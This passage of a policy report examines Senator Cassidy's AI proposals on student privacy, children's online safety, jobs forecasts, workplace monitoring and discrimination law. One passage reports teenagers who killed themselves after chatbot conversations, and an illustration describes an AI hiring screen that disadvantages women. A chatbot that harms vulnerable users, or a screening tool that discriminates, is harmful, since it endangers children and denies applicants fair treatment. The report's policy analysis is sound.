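The public list is also weak because the bill doesn't stop a district from buying from a listed company. FERPA already bars some companies that misuse student records from receiving more for at least five years. The bill's contract clause allows a school or a student to report a vendor but doesn't mention parents. That omission is odd because the bill is named after family empowerment, and young students are unlikely to write to the Secretary of Education themselves.

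### Objections to the bill

SIIA, a software industry group, objects that the bill departs from local control of education. In its 2023 reply to Cassidy, SIIA had asked for an active federal role to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and called education-specific guidelines "imperative". But it also wanted local and state officials to have the tools and knowledge to use AI, so its earlier position may be compatible with opposing federal conditions on those officials' contracts.

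The objection is more convincing about paperwork than about who runs the schools. Under the bill, districts would still decide whether to buy an AI tutor, which one to buy and how to teach with it. The seal and the model agreement are optional, and Congress has attached privacy conditions to school funding since 1974. But few districts could afford to turn down federal money, so the conditions are mandatory in practice. A small district would have to publish terms for every reading app as well as every AI tutor.

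School groups' early notices mostly described the bill. Pudelski (2025) wrote in *Wide Array of AI Legislation Introduced*, for the school superintendents' association AASA, that the bill focuses on "upgrading student privacy protections and parental choice". The Council for Exceptional Children's *HELP Committee Chair Cassidy Introduces Bill to Safeguard Use of AI* presented it to special educators as a way to strengthen privacy while promoting responsible use.

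The chief executive of Securly, which sells online safety software to schools, welcomed the bill as a "first step" (Klein, 2025, *Congress Wants to Protect Kids Using AI*). But she compared AI to water or air, because companies will build it into every tool. That points to a gap in the contract rule. Parents would see the privacy terms before the district signs, but the bill wouldn't require another notice if the vendor of the district's math software added a chatbot the following year under the same contract.

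Enforcement is a bigger worry. Walsh (2026) reported in *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* that in 2026 the federal government was increasingly using student privacy law in disputes with school districts over gender identity. An administration with those priorities might not spend much time on software contracts. Cassidy seems to have expected enforcement to vary with the presidency, since his bill gives a vendor that loses its appeal another one only if the administration changed while the first was pending. He also defined "Secretary" to include any cabinet official who takes over the Education Department's functions, so the bill could still apply if the department were abolished.

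The bill has stalled, even though Cassidy chairs the HELP Committee, to which it was referred. It had no cosponsors in May 2026, and in September Modern Action, another bill tracker, still listed the referral as the latest action. On 30 July 2026, the day it approved HIPRA, the committee also held its first significant session on school bills in this Congress. AASA's *Senate HELP Committee Passes Several K-12 Bills* (2026) lists measures on reading, dyslexia and the Education Department's powers, but not the LIFE with AI Act. In November 2026 Becca Balint, a Democratic representative from Vermont, introduced a House bill on student data and technology guidelines for schools, according to *Balint introduces bill on data privacy protections, tech guidelines for schools* (Oliver, 2026).

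### State standards for AI

Cassidy had already cosponsored a smaller bill on what students learn, the RAISE Act. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2025, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, also cosponsored it. Apart from its title, the U.S. Senate's *Recommending Artificial Intelligence Standards in Education Act of 2025* (2025) consists of a single amendment. Federal law requires states to have academic standards in mathematics, reading and science, and lets them set standards in any other subject. The bill would add the words "including standards for artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies".

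In Ripon Advance's *Cassidy cosponsors bipartisan bill to encourage states to set AI educational standards*, Cassidy says the bill "gives states the authority to develop their own AI curriculum". States already have that authority. The bill offers them encouragement but no money, deadline or model standards, so it is easy to support and unlikely to change much. It too is missing from AASA's list of the bills HELP took up in July, and in May 2026 AIP's *Recommending Artificial Intelligence Standards in Education (RAISE) Act of 2025* recorded no action since the bill's introduction.

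### Children outside the classroom

The LIFE with AI Act does not cover a student who asks ChatGPT for help from a personal account at home, because the school has no contract with the company and keeps no record of the conversation. Cassidy has approached this problem in other ways.

On 30 September 2025, Cassidy and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots (Cassidy, 2025). They asked six questions, with answers due by 15 October. Four were about how OpenAI checks users' ages, what content it restricts, whether people audit the service to keep children off it, and how it prevents prompts that break its rules from shaping later models. The other two, about tracking "adverse events" and collecting safety information after an incident, used the language of drug safety, where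 companies report harm that appears once a medicine is on sale. The senators didn't propose a similar reporting system in the letter.

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors, on the same day that Cassidy introduced the LIFE with AI Act. Klein quotes Amelia Vance, a student privacy specialist, on how unusual the proposal is: "This is not a parental consent. It's a ban". Cassidy's bills rely mainly on notice, consent and limits on data. The GUARD Act was due for a committee vote at the end of April 2026, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

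His most substantial work on children's safety is with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) would update a 1998 law that protects children under 13. It would extend protection to teenagers up to 16, who would give consent for themselves (Congressional Record, 2026). It would ban advertising that uses minors' personal data to target them individually, limit what data companies collect and how long they keep it, and let families delete it. These duties would apply when a company knows a user is a minor or when the circumstances make it obvious, but companies wouldn't have to verify users' ages. States could pass stricter laws.

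COPPA 2.0 could also affect the district's AI tutor. The FTC could let a written agreement with the school replace parents' consent, but only if the company used the children's data "solely" for education. This limit is firmer than the LIFE with AI Act's promise to obey existing law. But letting schools decide for parents fits poorly with a seal that rewards schools for asking parents. COPPA 2.0 also exempts most nonprofits, probably including Khan Academy, which makes the tutor Cassidy praised in 2023. The LIFE with AI Act would cover Khan Academy's contracts with schools.

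On 5 March 2026, Markey and Cassidy asked the Senate to pass COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent, and no senator objected to taking it up. Markey complained that a House committee was working on a weaker version the same day. On 29 June the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that a late compromise had added privacy protections for minors and allowed stricter state laws, which brought the package closer to what Markey and Cassidy wanted.

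The remaining dispute was mostly about another bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, whose Senate supporters want platforms to have a legal duty of care toward children. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in August, along with bills on chatbots, young people's privacy when they use AI, and AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The House and Senate would have to agree on a compromise before this Congress ends.

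## What does he say about AI, jobs and the workplace?

Cassidy recommends less about work than about medicine or schools. In the white paper he names job displacement, working conditions and discrimination as problems for policymakers, but he also thinks AI's benefits for workers get too little attention. His examples include lip-reading software for disabled workers and scheduling tools that fit shifts around family care. Existing federal law covers discrimination broadly, barely covers the monitoring of workers, and generally lets employers replace people with software.

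### Forecasts of job losses

Cassidy cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. He also cites a 2020 World Economic Forum estimate that technology could displace 85 million jobs by 2025, while 97 million new ones might appear.

The Goldman Sachs figure adds up pieces of work from many jobs. If software could do a quarter of the work of each of four accountants, that would equal one job, although all four might stay employed. Cassidy blurs this when he writes that "about one-fourth of jobs could be replaced", because the bank's estimate was up to a fourth of current work. The World Economic Forum based its forecast on a survey of employers from before ChatGPT existed. The forecast's deadline has passed, but it is hard to check because employment statistics don't record which jobs technology created or destroyed.

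Cassidy expects AI to change work gradually. He argues that many jobs will disappear as workers retire or leave, and that 60 percent of today's workers hold jobs that did not exist in the 1940s. He writes that most companies struggle mainly to fill vacancies. That was reasonable in 2023, but by July 2025 unemployed Americans outnumbered job openings for the first time since 2021. A slowing economy, rather than AI, could explain the change.

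Cutting jobs by not replacing people who leave is gentler than layoffs, but it still hurts job seekers. When a company doesn't replace a clerk who retires, the person it would have hired has to look elsewhere.

There is more evidence of harm to young workers than to any other group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controlled for shocks that affected a whole company, but not for every other change in those occupations.

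The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption across the whole workforce in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In early 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed. These results would be consistent if AI had mostly reduced entry-level hiring, which is close to the gradual change Cassidy predicted. They don't show the effects of more capable systems since then.

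### Retraining

Cassidy's preferred remedy is to train workers for new tasks. He points to other senators' bills, including one by Tim Kaine and Mike Braun to extend Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students, to short job-training courses. Congress adopted that idea in the July 2025 budget law, for which Cassidy's committee drafted the Senate's education provisions. Since July 2026, the grants have been available for courses of 8 to 15 weeks. The courses don't have to involve AI, and welding courses, for example, can qualify.

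Cassidy casts doubt on forecasts of job losses by citing research showing that experts fail to predict even the most common future job titles. That uncertainty also weakens the case for retraining, because a government that can't predict which jobs will exist may pay for the wrong courses. Retraining does little for a recent computer science graduate who has the skills but can't find a first job.

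His labor agenda as chair has been broader than AI. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Chairman Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on Members’ Legislative Efforts*, he promotes health and retirement benefits that workers can take from job to job and praises bills on employee stock ownership, but he doesn't mention AI. Portable benefits could still help someone who loses a salaried job to software and starts freelancing. The training provisions in his LIFE with AI Act are for teachers.

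### The October 2025 hearing

The HELP Committee held a hearing on AI, families and workers on 9 October 2025. ACTE's *Senate HELP Committee Holds Hearing on the Potential Uses of AI* (2025) lists five witnesses:

- Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and medicine at Stanford
- John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank
- Harriet Pearson of the consultancy Axia Advisory
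- Juliet Schor, a professor at Boston College who studies shorter working weeks
- Carlos Aramayo, president of a local of the hospitality union UNITE HERE

Cassidy said that AI was certain to disrupt work, but "it does not have to be a bad disruption." According to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI’s Impact on American Families*, he said that AI might create more jobs than it destroys and that Americans needed training to stay competitive. He also wanted "safeguards in place between AI and workers", though he didn't say what they should be.

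Three days earlier, Sanders had published a much darker forecast by his Senate HELP Committee minority staff. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, almost two-thirds of the roughly 150 million that existed in 2023.

To get the number, the staff took 15,638 tasks from a federal database of occupations and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model rate how far technology could automate each one within ten years: fully, partly, only with a human involved, or not at all. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation, and added up the results. The estimate for heavy-truck drivers was 47 percent, or about 1.03 million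 jobs.

The main weakness is the conversion from tasks to workers. Automating half of a nurse's tasks could lead a hospital to employ fewer nurses, or to give each patient more care with the same number. The outcome depends on costs, regulation and demand, which a rating of tasks doesn't account for. The total also leaves out any new jobs. GPT-4.1 has no special information about what technology will do by 2035, so even thousands of its ratings are still guesses.

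The staff's table also seems to count some people twice. Its figures imply about 3.9 million home health aides and another 3.9 million personal care aides, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single figure of just under 4 million for both. Correcting this would lower the total by only about a million, so the error matters less than the staff's method.

The minority staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call their result one potential future. But they present a Goldman Sachs estimate of how much work is exposed to automation as a forecast that 300 million jobs will be lost. They also list layoffs at companies that are adopting AI, such as 27,000 at Amazon since 2022, without showing that AI caused them. A JPMorgan Chase executive gave better evidence when she said she expected operations headcount to fall by about 10 percent in five years as the bank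 used new AI tools.

Sanders thinks the owners of AI will keep the gains unless the law makes them share, and that could be true even if the losses were a tenth of the 97 million figure. His remedies include a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on large corporations that automate, and worker-elected directors. Cassidy's training would help workers compete for the jobs that remain, while most of Sanders's proposals would change how companies divide their income. Both support employee ownership. Sanders wants to expand it with a federal bank, and Cassidy worked on an Employee Ownership Act that the Senate passed unanimously.

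### Monitoring and working conditions

There is little federal law on workplace monitoring for the safeguards Cassidy asked for at the hearing to build on. Employers can log keystrokes, track eye movements and film drivers. His white paper cites *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a claim by a man fired over emails he sent on his employer's system. The court found that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy, even though the company had assured employees that their emails would stay confidential.

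Cassidy also gives examples of monitoring that protects workers. The retailer Marks & Spencer reported 80 percent fewer incidents at a distribution center after it installed cameras with software that spotted unsafe behavior. But Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United told a Senate forum that hospitals used monitoring data to make nurses work faster and take more patients than was safe.

Some agencies had begun to apply existing law. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board argued that intrusive monitoring could interfere with workers' right to organize, and Cassidy asked employers how they were preparing. The general counsel's successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also withdrew a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable technology at work, according to the law firm Seyfarth's review, *EEOC-Initiated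 Litigation* (2026).

Cassidy's best evidence that AI can improve work is *Generative AI at Work*, a study of customer support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. A software company gave its agents a tool that read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could ignore. Because the company introduced the tool gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. In the 2023 working paper, which Cassidy cites, agents with the tool resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. In the version published in 2025, which covers 5,172 agents, the gain is 15 percent. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

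Cassidy adds that attrition fell by 8.6 percent, "suggesting lower stress levels among employees". The researchers did find lower attrition, mainly among newer agents, but people can stay in a job for reasons other than low stress. The study also covers only one company and doesn't show how many agents it would eventually need. If each agent resolves 15 percent more issues and customers don't ask for more help, the company could do the same work with about 13 percent fewer agents, even if the tool makes the job easier.

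### How a hiring screen can discriminate

Title VII bans two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer rejects women because they are women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule has an unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. Cassidy notes that most concerns about AI involve disparate impact.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for call-center jobs and an AI tool screens their résumés. The tool doesn't use an applicant's sex, but it marks applicants down for employment gaps, which are more common among women because more of them take time off to raise children. It passes 60 men and 40 women, so the women's pass rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under federal guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact.

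The employer can still defend the screen by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If employment gaps did predict poor performance, the women would have to identify an equally effective, less discriminatory screen that the employer refused to use. Cassidy leaves out this defense when he writes that unequal exclusion is "the only concern" under Title VII. The defense is the most useful part of the law for AI because it forces an employer to find out whether the software measures anything relevant. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes this point in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

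The white paper's last question is whether "technology-neutral" discrimination laws like Title VII are sufficient. As written, Title VII handles the call-center example well, since it applies to an algorithm as it would to a written test. Later developments mostly concerned enforcement.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In May 2023 the EEOC published advice on AI hiring tools. *EEOC reminds employers that Title VII applies to AI*, a note from the law firm Constangy, describes it as essentially a reminder that the usual rules for selection procedures apply. Cassidy wants agencies to take a very similar approach. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that the EEOC removed this document and its 2022 advice on AI and disability in early 2025, after Andrea Lucas became acting chair. The HELP Committee, chaired by Cassidy, approved Lucas for another term that year.

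President Trump went further in April 2025, when he ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that this liability pushes employers to rebalance outcomes by race. An employer could respond to unequal outcomes by favoring one group, which would be disparate treatment. But it could also drop the rule about employment gaps, or show that the rule predicts performance.

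The EEOC then told its staff to close every pending charge based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025) explains that the people who filed them would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days. Seyfarth adds that the agency eliminated the roles of many of its statisticians and labor economists. Their work matters because small samples can mislead. If the tool had passed six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

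In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, the opinion would treat hiring screens as "presumptively job-related" and allow objections only to those with "no plausible job-relatedness". The call-center tool would probably pass, because an employer could plausibly argue that a steady work history shows reliability. Former EEOC officials replied that the department had relied on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

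The EEOC also moved to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency planned to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. The withdrawal could leave employers less sure how to defend a hiring screen. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion could also make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for bias.

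None of this repeals Title VII. Workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. In one such case, *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants are suing a company that supplies screening software to many employers. A federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims against the supplier to proceed in 2024, and in 2025 she let applicants over 40 join together nationwide to pursue the age claims. If that approach survives, workers could use existing law to challenge a shared algorithm by suing its supplier, without a separate case against every employer that uses it. The Supreme Court could weaken that approach, however. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that a pending school admissions case could affect disparate impact in employment too.

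A new AI statute could give applicants information that Title VII doesn't, though it wouldn't fix weak enforcement if it also relied on the EEOC. A woman rejected by the call-center tool doesn't see its pass rates and may not know that software made the decision. New York City's law, which Cassidy mentions without describing, requires employers to tell applicants about such tools and publish the results of an annual bias audit. A federal version could help people use the rights they already have, even when the EEOC won't act for them.
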